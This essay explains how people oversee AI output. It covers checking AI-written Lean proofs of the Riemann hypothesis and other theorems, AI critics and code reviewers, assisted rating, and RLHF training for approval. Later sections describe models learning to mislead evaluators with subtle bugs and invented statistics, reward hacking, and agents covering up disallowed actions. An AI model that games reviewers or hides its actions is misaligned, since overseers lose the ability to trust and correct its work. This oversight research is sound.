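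The kernel gives some protection against the opposite mistake, a statement that claims too much. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, includes a flawed version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The flawed version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but nobody can prove it because it is false. A finished proof is therefore evidence that a statement doesn't claim too much, but not that it claims enough.

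Until recently, formal proofs were too laborious for routine use. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and had about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI agents had written in 11 days.

### Seventeen million lines on the Riemann hypothesis

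Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros carry information about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break.

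The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. These communities, who maintain and use Lean and its main library, applied four tests that Xena had set out nine days earlier.

They confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. This was easier because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it carefully. They also confirmed that the code compiles, meaning Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported doing this. Their reports matter because few readers could compile the code themselves. Xena's author ran out of memory when trying to compile the Fermat proof, and succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

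Two separate tools then confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines was exactly the statement in Mathlib. Finally, several independently written checkers accepted the proof. They ran on an exported file containing only the proof, so no malicious code in the original could affect the result.

The part left for a person to read is very short. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* sets out the formal statements and what each clause excludes. In Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½. The exception for negative even numbers is needed because the function is zero at all of them.

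The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it an arbitrary one. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, recount that the first formal statement of the hypothesis lacked the exception for 1. If the arbitrary value had been zero, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. The value is about −0.977, so the omission was harmless, but it took two other mathematicians to notice the risk. Loeffler and Stoll warn that an AI system could prove a statement that resembles a famous conjecture but is easier.

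Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's kernel and a second, independently written kernel both accepted the proof. The checks covered five theorems, including the generalised hypothesis for a related family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

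On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein found that it proves the same five statements from the same three axioms, and six kernels accepted it after a five-hour run. The shorter version builds on a different release of Mathlib, so the same wording depends on slightly different lower-level definitions. Artificial Wasteland reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT found the top-level definitions unchanged but had not formally checked that the two versions are equivalent.

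Having many checkers protects against a bug in any one of them. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people using AI found a number of bugs in the Lean kernel and other checkers during 2026. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had never seen one do so without being asked. He responded by writing a checker and formally proving that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. This checker was among those that accepted Alpöge's proof.

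Even these results needed some interpretation. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists two older checkers that stopped without a verdict because they did not support one construction in the proof. Its table labels this result "declined" and explains that it is not a rejection. Another checker reached its time limit on five files and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit. A display that showed only "passed" or "failed" could have cast doubt on a correct proof.

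Mathematicians knew that the proof was correct before they could follow it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with AI help, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it did not prove. Someone who wants to learn from the proof needs to wait for the guide, but an overseer who only has to accept or reject the result does not.

### When the definitions are the hard part

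The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check by reading its statement. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification says that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long.

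Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete formal proof on 26 October. Company staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce the proof, which has about 43.1 million lines. The work uncovered 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, as well as many misprints and other small errors. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say that a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem had a flaw they had to work around. Human readers had relied on this literature for decades, so the formal check caught problems that expert review had missed.

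However, Mathlib does not yet define most of the sporadic groups. Xena estimates that the formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. Some conjectures are even harder to state. A recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, not including a proof of the conjecture.

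| Result | Length of the formal proof | Lines behind the statement, beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, original proof | 17 million lines | None |
| Riemann hypothesis, shortened proof | About 76,000 lines | None |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines | About 5,600 |
| Hodge conjecture | No proof | More than 10,000 |

So the length of a proof hardly affects how much a person has to judge. According to Xena, the proof itself is by far the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly. If a faulty definition left a real simple group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But a definition that was too broad would add groups to the list and leave the theorem true, like the faulty definition of a prime.

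Mathematicians can test definitions by proving familiar facts about them. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) constructs 15 of the sporadic groups and proves that each is simple and has the right number of elements. A definition with a serious mistake would probably fail such a test. Someone could apply the same test to Axiom's definitions, or prove that they describe the same groups as Höhn's.

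A reader can also misunderstand which theorem a computer has checked. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of 290 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw a label such as "checked in Lean" at the top of the paper could easily assume it applied to the main result. An interface can prevent this by showing the checked statement beside the paper's own theorem.

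### Goals that have no specification

Few kinds of work have a specification as precise as the Riemann hypothesis. In ordinary software, people can usually specify part of what they want. Lahiri reports that rules written by language models caught only one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection from Java projects. The rules are still useful, since they found some bugs that an established tool had missed.

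Other goals have no agreed specification. Suppose a city asks an AI system for a wise housing policy. A program can check that the budget adds up and that the plan provides for 5,000 new homes, but not whether the homes are worth the loss of a park, because residents who agree on every fact may still disagree about that. The city could adopt a measurable target, such as a 10% fall in rents within five years, but nobody could check that before approving the policy. The city could also meet the target because it had become a worse place to live.

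Research plans raise a similar problem because their value depends on discoveries nobody has made yet, and even experts often disagree about which plans are good. A program could confirm that a plan includes a control group and stays within its budget, but a dull plan could pass both checks.

Partial checks are still useful for this kind of work because they leave the overseer more time for the questions that need judgement. But a row of passed checks can make the whole output look verified, as the green ticks in the Microsoft study may have done. A designer can reduce this risk by listing the requirements that no program has checked as prominently as those that passed. Another risk is that a system trained to pass the checks may learn to satisfy them without doing the rest of the job well.

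## AI critics, suggested answers and tasks split into parts

A second AI system can help a person judge things that no program can check, such as whether a housing policy is wise or a chatbot's reply is misleading. It can point out flaws as a critic, suggest answers to choose from, or split the judgement into smaller questions. All three methods help with the comparison stage of evaluation.

### One function, three kinds of help

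*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of code that is easy to misjudge. A function must open files inside a folder called /safedir and no others. An AI system writes a version that accepts any path beginning with "/safedir". This looks right, but it would also open files in a folder called /safedir_old.

A critic attaches a comment to the faulty line, explaining that a path can begin with the folder's name without being inside the folder. The overseer decides whether the comment is correct and whether the problem matters. If the critic misses the flaw, the overseer may take the lack of a comment as a sign that the code is safe. The overseer may also reject sound code if the critic invents a flaw.

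With candidate answers, the overseer might choose from three verdicts, each with a reason: the function is safe because it checks every path, it lets a similarly named folder through, or it crashes when a file is missing. A mistake gets through if the right verdict isn't on the list, or if a wrong one comes with a more convincing reason.

An assistant might split the task into three questions: does the function check every path, does it compare the path with the permitted folder, and does it refuse paths that fail? The overseer answers these questions, or confirms the assistant's answers, and combines them into a verdict. Here the correct answer to all three is yes, but the function is still unsafe because a path can pass the check without being inside the folder, and none of the questions covers this.

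### From summaries to CriticGPT

These methods make oversight easier only if judging the help is easier than judging the output. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give the example that verifying a bug in a program is easier than finding one. At OpenAI, they trained a language model to summarise texts and criticise summaries. One summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. The story ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve", so a reader can quickly confirm the critique.

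In one experiment, people wrote as many criticisms of a summary as they could, either alone or with up to eight AI critiques to help them. Some summaries contained a flaw that another person had hidden there. Participants found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them, and took about as long either way.

Participants with help might have accepted whatever the model suggested, so Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had hidden the flaws to judge the participants' criticisms. These judges considered 71% of the criticisms valid when participants had help and 73% when they did not. The help therefore led to more criticisms of about the same quality. But participants who had help and had been told to look for flaws still missed more than half of the hidden ones.

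Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but that their summaries were harder to criticise. The tests suggested that the models had relevant knowledge about flaws that they left out of their critiques, so an overseer reading the critiques would not benefit from it.

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to computer programs with CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into AI-written code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Then they rated several critiques of the altered code against one another. Because they knew about at least one real bug, they could tell which critiques had found it, however persuasive the others were. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT through RLHF.

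Contractors who reviewed the code without help had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these contractors did. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of comparisons. The paper describes these as comparisons with human critiques, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* describes them as comparisons with ChatGPT's critiques.

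Researchers also used CriticGPT to check ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. Some of the difference may be because CriticGPT picked out the worse answers, but that would also help an overseer with limited time.

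### Real flaws and invented ones

A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs and also invents more. To control this balance, McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT write many possible critiques of the same code and chose the one with the highest value of

score = reward model's rating + length bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which miss fewer real bugs but contain more invented ones and more trivial complaints. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance would be best for training a model on the resulting ratings.

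Contractors also wrote critiques with CriticGPT's help. Each started with a critique that CriticGPT had filled in, and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments but added them less often. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer invented bugs. The contractors mainly filtered CriticGPT's claims, which removes invented bugs but doesn't find the real bugs that CriticGPT missed.

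The code in these tests was short and did not span several files, and the rate of invented bugs remained high. McAleese and colleagues also did not test whether ratings made with a critic's help produce a better model. They warn that a critic may remove some human biases and introduce others.

OpenAI's later code reviewer puts fewer false alarms ahead of catching every bug. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain the choice with a formula for the value of showing a comment:

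value = P × S − V − (1 − P) × F.

P is the chance that the comment is correct, S is the loss it prevents if it is correct, V is the effort of checking it, and F is the extra damage from a false alarm. Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct saves 20 minutes on average, whereas one with a 20% chance loses a minute. If catching the bug would save only five minutes, even a comment that is certain to be correct saves no time overall.

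Trębacz and colleagues argue that developers will bypass a reviewer that raises many false alarms, even if it finds many bugs. They prefer an over-sensitive critic for automated checks during training. When people use a reviewer that comments less often, a lack of comments is weaker evidence of good code, because the reviewer may have detected a possible bug but given it too low a confidence score to report. They warn that teams could start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of good code.

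### Critics in everyday code review

CriticGPT was given only a question and an answer, but newer AI reviewers can read a whole codebase and run programs. Trębacz and colleagues found that this access helped their reviewer catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. Like an executable check, such a reviewer can add observations that were not on the overseer's screen.

Developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. On code written entirely by the company's own agent, the figure was 46%. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer still works on AI-written code, even though the same underlying model writes and reviews it. But these percentages are an imperfect measure of accuracy, since developers can act on a mistaken comment, and they don't account for bugs the reviewer missed.

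The figures in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) have the same limitation. After the company introduced a team of reviewing agents, which cannot approve changes, the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, although some may have ignored a wrong finding without marking it. In one case, the agents flagged a one-line change that would have stopped a service from authenticating its users, and the engineer said they would have missed the problem.

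Developers seem less satisfied in open-source projects. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 GitHub projects. By the paper's measure, developers acted on about 71% of the comments, but this includes any thread that someone marked as resolved, whether or not they fixed anything. When developers discussed a comment but left it unresolved, the most common reasons were that the suggestion was wrong or that they had designed the code that way on purpose.

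Comments that included a suggested edit were more likely to be resolved. In Norman's terms, the edit narrows the gulf of execution, because it gives the developer a change ready to apply. But it doesn't necessarily help the developer judge whether the comment is right.

A controlled experiment was less encouraging than these deployment figures. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and had 29 developers review them. The developers worked alone, from a GPT-4 review, or from a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted problem. Those who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of the issues it raised. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but did not find more of the serious ones.

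Developers in both assisted conditions looked mainly at the places mentioned in the review. This did little harm when the list of bugs was complete, but a weaker critic's list can draw attention away from the worst bug. Even the complete list saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Today's AI reviewers are much better than GPT-4, so they should miss fewer serious bugs, but overseers may still search less for bugs that aren't on the list.

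AI critics may also focus on different things than people do. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that the latest language models drew most of their criticism of research papers from the appendices, but did not examine whether the criticism was valid. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describes research in which reviews of agents' code focused on style over deeper concerns. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers systematically overcorrect when judging whether code meets its requirements. For this reason, *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) counts the errors a reviewer fixes separately from those it introduces.

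AI feedback on the overseer's own comments may be easier to use. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) cites a field experiment at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, where this kind of feedback made human reviewers' comments more specific and actionable.

AI critics don't always assist a human overseer. According to research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), many AI-written pull requests receive no review, and automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing on the rest. Critics can also advise a coding agent directly, which raised the success rates of six agents in *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026). Such advice may leave fewer errors in the code, but it doesn't help a person find those that remain.

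### Candidate answers and split tasks on 3,957 items

The most detailed evidence on the other two methods comes from Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters had to decide, for example, whether a trading agent had deceived its manager or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Other items tested factual knowledge, reasoning or judgements about bias.

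416 raters made 35,613 judgements. Three people rated each item without help, three with candidate answers and three with the task split into parts. The most common answer in each group counted as the group's verdict. Shi and colleagues compared these verdicts with the answers of two AI models working alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They had chosen datasets on which a screening model was right less than 70% of the time, so the results concern tasks that were hard for AI.

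Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

Sonnet suggested up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. The interface showed them in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence, to discourage raters from just choosing the one it was most confident in. For the split tasks, Gemini broke the question into parts, answered those it was confident about and left the rest for the rater. It could then divide any unresolved part further, or combine the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

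The table compares each method with unaided raters on the same items. The values in the second row and the assisted values in the last row are inferred from the reported figures.

| | No help, compared with Sonnet | Candidate answers from Sonnet | No help, compared with Gemini | Tasks split by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
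| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Share of all items where people corrected the AI | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |

Both methods changed overall accuracy by at most two points, but people corrected about 40% fewer of the AI's errors. The effects also differed greatly between tasks. Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on the questions about bias, but candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions. For detailed plans that a robot should have refused, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with split tasks. People therefore wrongly accepted about 19% and 15% of these unsafe plans, up from about 10%.

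Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons are observational. They recruited raters for each condition in separate studies and have no record showing random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Since one model supplied all the candidate answers and the other split all the tasks, the experiment can't separate the method's effect from the model's. The assistants also lacked web search, which the models had when they answered questions from two of the factual datasets on their own. A rater could therefore make the same error as the AI's standalone answer without having seen it in the advice.

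The fall in corrections is still hard to dismiss, because it appeared with both methods and fits DeepMind's finding that an AI's verdicts mislead people when the AI is wrong. It is less certain how much of the fall the assistance caused.

### How accuracy can rise while corrections fall

Let p be the share of items the AI gets right. Following Shi and colleagues, let q₁ be people's accuracy on those items and q₀ their accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong. Then

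overall accuracy = p × q₁ + (1 − p) × q₀,

useful corrections = (1 − p) × q₀.

Gemini was right on about 63.4% of the items. When tasks were split into parts, people's accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points on those items and fell by 14.4 points on the items Gemini got wrong. Overall accuracy therefore rose by about two points (0.634 × 11.5 − 0.366 × 14.4). Useful corrections are possible only where Gemini is wrong, so they fell from 13.2% of all items to 8.0%.

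A rater who copied all of Sonnet's answers would score 65.3%, better than the 62.5% people scored alone, but would never correct any of Sonnet's errors. If a study reported only overall accuracy, this would look like an improvement in oversight.

The average becomes more misleading as the AI improves. If the AI were right on 90% of items and splitting tasks had the same two effects, overall accuracy would rise by nearly nine points even though people caught far fewer of the AI's errors. Evaluations of oversight tools therefore need to report q₀ separately and include enough AI errors to measure it.

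### When the assistant has already filled in the answer

Splitting a task is meant to leave the uncertain parts to the person, but on questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. Raters therefore mostly reviewed the model's answers instead of supplying judgements it lacked.

In one example, raters had to say which of two replies a user had preferred. Gemini split this task into questions about which reply was more empathetic and detailed, whether the two shared the same text, and which was better overall, and it answered them all itself. All three unaided raters correctly chose the first reply, but all three with the split task chose the second, which Gemini had favoured. The raters could not see the earlier conversation, so disagreeing with the user was not necessarily a mistake in reasoning. But the smaller questions gave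 those with the split task little chance to form their own view.

Splitting a task into parts can also create errors that the assistant would not have made alone. For a question about a Danish film director, Gemini's own final answer was correct, but the three raters saw only its answers to the parts. Each started from a different suggested fact and arrived at a different wrong director.

Another danger is that the smaller questions may not address the purpose of the judgement. Shi and colleagues describe earlier work by Xu and colleagues in which splitting helped with factual and reading questions but failed for detecting deception. The smaller questions were about the topic of a conversation, not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

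Suggesting candidate answers leaves the original question unchanged, but raters often failed to recognise the right answer when it was on the list. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception dataset and 16% on the dataset of preferred replies.

In one conversation, an AI system gave a user a health statistic that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters judged the second message deceptive, which matched the reference answer. The three assisted raters also saw a list of candidate answers, which included this one and another arguing that the system had truthfully said it didn't know. Two of them chose the latter. They could see both arguments, but to recognise the right one they had to compare the two messages themselves.

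Splitting has worked better when people used it to check an AI evaluator. *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that marks the passages behind an evaluator's score and rates each one separately. In an explanation of immune cells for a young child, for instance, it might mark "shooting their special microscopic guns" as engaging but unsuitable for the child's age. Using the system, ten practitioners found 48% more cases in which the evaluator was inconsistent or disagreed with their judgement than they did using overall scores and explanations. The sample was small, and the participants were looking for the evaluator's mistakes. But each smaller judgement was easier to dispute because it was attached to a passage they could read.

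### Choosing between the person and the AI

A system can collect the person's and the AI's answers separately and choose between them, as DeepMind's fact-checking system did, instead of showing people the AI's suggestions. This keeps the person's judgement independent, but it requires a way to decide which answer to use.

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human groups. Even when they picked the routing rule that performed best on the test items for each combination, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than with the better of the two sources alone. Some combinations improved accuracy, but routing missed most of the possible gain.

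The main difficulty was that confidence did not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among the human raters.

Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer about unsafe robot plans in all five attempts. A rule that treated agreement between attempts as confidence therefore kept Sonnet's answer in 39 cases where people were right. Across the three datasets on unsafe plans and deception, this rule and two others based on the question's content all missed the same roughly 59% of available human corrections.

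Help can make the choice even harder. Raters whose tasks were split into parts were more confident, so a rule that compared confidence chose their answers more often. The combined system was 0.5 points less accurate with these raters than with unaided ones, although the uncertainty interval includes zero.

Replacing the person with a second AI would not solve the problem. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60 with each other, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and people's. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall. A less accurate judge can therefore give a more useful second opinion if it makes different errors.

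### Asking for a judgement before showing help

Asking for the overseer's judgement before the help appears is one way to keep it independent. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for prompts that make people think before they accept advice. Shi and colleagues did not test this remedy, but they suggest it because earlier work found that such prompts can reduce over-reliance.

Overseers who make an initial judgement before seeing the AI's advice cannot copy it, but they may still abandon their judgement afterwards, as some of the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study did. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer from the start, so it can't show whether answering first prevented further losses.

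The interface could also record the overseer's first judgement and send the case to another reviewer if the overseer changes it after seeing the assistant's help. This would preserve evidence of disagreement even when the overseer gives in. It would also let an organisation measure how often its assistant leads people to abandon correct answers, if it later learns which answers were right.

Other prompts that force reflection have produced mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people looked for errors in AI-written plans and drafts. Those given a prompt about assumptions were the most accurate, and those given a "what if" prompt the least. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from people given no prompt. Evidently, making people stop and think is not enough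 if the prompt makes them think about the wrong things.

An initial judgement also takes time on every item, including those the AI got right. Suppose it adds two minutes to each of 100 items, and the AI makes errors as often as Sonnet did. If the initial judgement preserved every correction that people make without help, they would correct 12.7 errors instead of 7.1. Each additional correction would require about 36 minutes of extra work. If the AI were wrong on only 5% of the items and the other rates stayed the same, each would take about four hours. That may be worthwhile for preventing a dangerous action but not for fixing a clumsy sentence.

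Organisations could save time by asking for an initial judgement on only some items. But if they chose only the items on which the AI is least confident, they would miss its confident errors, as DeepMind's routing rule did, so they also need to include a random sample and the highest-stakes decisions. Shi and colleagues recommend testing remedies on confidently wrong answers for the same reason. They also found that large increases in raters' time did not consistently improve accuracy, so extra time alone is not evidence that a remedy works.

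An option that takes less effort is to have the assistant supply quotations and calculations but leave the decisive question blank, much as the DeepMind interface that showed only evidence left the verdict to the rater. The overseer would then have to make the final comparison, but without doing the whole task twice. Nobody has yet shown that this preserves more corrections when a task is split into parts.

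## Outputs trained to win approval

The meter on the water tank may be wrong, but its errors do not shift towards the ones the operator misses. Interface designers usually assume this when they watch people use a display, find out which problems users miss, and make those problems easier to see. The improvement lasts because the tank does not change in response to the new design.

RLHF breaks this assumption because it rewards a model for winning raters' approval. If raters overlook a certain kind of mistake, outputs containing it earn as much reward as correct ones. Training then does nothing to remove the mistake, and may make it more common if correct answers are harder to produce.

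### How approval can rise when accuracy doesn't

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly. The overseer accepts every correct answer and catches 24 of the 40 wrong ones, so the approval rate is 76%. Training can raise this rate by making more answers correct, or by replacing mistakes the overseer catches with mistakes the overseer misses. If the overseer starts missing 12 of those 24 mistakes and the number of correct answers stays at 60, approval rises to 88%. The model looks better to the overseer, although the false acceptance rate has risen from 40% to 70%.

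Training makes outputs that score well more likely, and a subtle mistake scores better than an obvious one, so all of this can happen without any intention to deceive.

A model can also exploit flaws in an automatic score, such as a reward model's, without fooling people. For example, an older summarising system earned high automatic scores for summaries that people could barely read. People reject such summaries as soon as they see them, so this kind of failure is less dangerous for oversight than a mistake that gets past both the automatic score and the person.

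### A test with 45 evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training produces such mistakes when nobody instructs the model to mislead. They used two small open models with about seven billion parameters each. A version of Llama 2 answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. A version of DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

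For the reading task, the researchers tried two rewards. One came from a model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from a general model of human preferences built with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to do the same for the programming task, so they studied how their evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of the roughly 34 tests supplied with each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between different evaluators' verdicts.

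The 35 evaluators for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage on the screen and had three minutes for each answer. The ten evaluators for the programming task were students with experience in Python. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests on it. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

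| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so they compare the same questions. With the task-specific reward, evaluators on the reading task did worse than random guessing.

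Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, which means the averages don't just reflect a few gullible people.

### Errors that avoid the usual checks

In one programming problem, a clerk sells 25-rouble tickets to a queue of people who each hold a 25-, 50- or 100-rouble note. The program has to work out whether the clerk can give everyone change. The original model's program looked up the previous people in the queue without checking that there were any, a common mistake that evaluators easily caught. The program written after RLHF was also wrong, but it didn't make that mistake. It passed all five tests the evaluators wrote, which misled them.

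In another case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the tests supplied with the problem. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the supplied tests but failed the evaluators' first test. So the evaluators' tests, which resembled the reward, made the worse program look better. The supplied tests, most of which were not used in the reward, still exposed the errors. This is a good reason to keep some checks out of training.

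The incorrect programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied more on their own tests, the kind of check the model had learned to pass in training.

On the reading task, the model's arguments became more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. After reading an argument with made-up statistics about academic publishing, one evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." A program that looks for each quotation in the source, like the one in DeepMind's fact-checking assistant, could catch invented quotations. But the model also used genuine lines from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, and the program would not catch those.

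### What happened when correctness was the reward

Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for true correctness. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right option, and the programming model only for passing all the supplied tests. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell. False acceptance increased much less than it had with the original rewards. The reading model's arguments were generally unconvincing, so evaluators often answered that they were unsure. Evaluators of the programs became more confident and better calibrated. The comparison suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the harm.

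The reading result has a possible weakness because the model may not have been given the passage. The paper's summary of its training data lists only the question and the options as input. Without the passage, the model would have had little chance of finding the right answer, and arguing more persuasively would have been the easiest way to raise its score. But the summary may be incomplete, since Wen and colleagues also describe the model quoting from passages. The programming result doesn't have this problem, but its reward came from an imitation of hurried human testing, not from human ratings.

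Both models were also very small by today's standards. The experiment is good evidence that training for approval can make errors harder to catch, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in current systems. Some later work studies reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) examines training in which AI systems supply the feedback, and *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) looks for a learned precursor to reward hacking.

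In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions, which is more direct evidence that current models sometimes mislead overseers. These incidents don't show that training for approval caused the behavior, but they make misleading displays a practical concern.

### Training a strong model to convince a weak one

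Rewarding only correct answers gives a model no incentive to persuade, but it can still make the model's work harder to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging these as judging less optimised ones.

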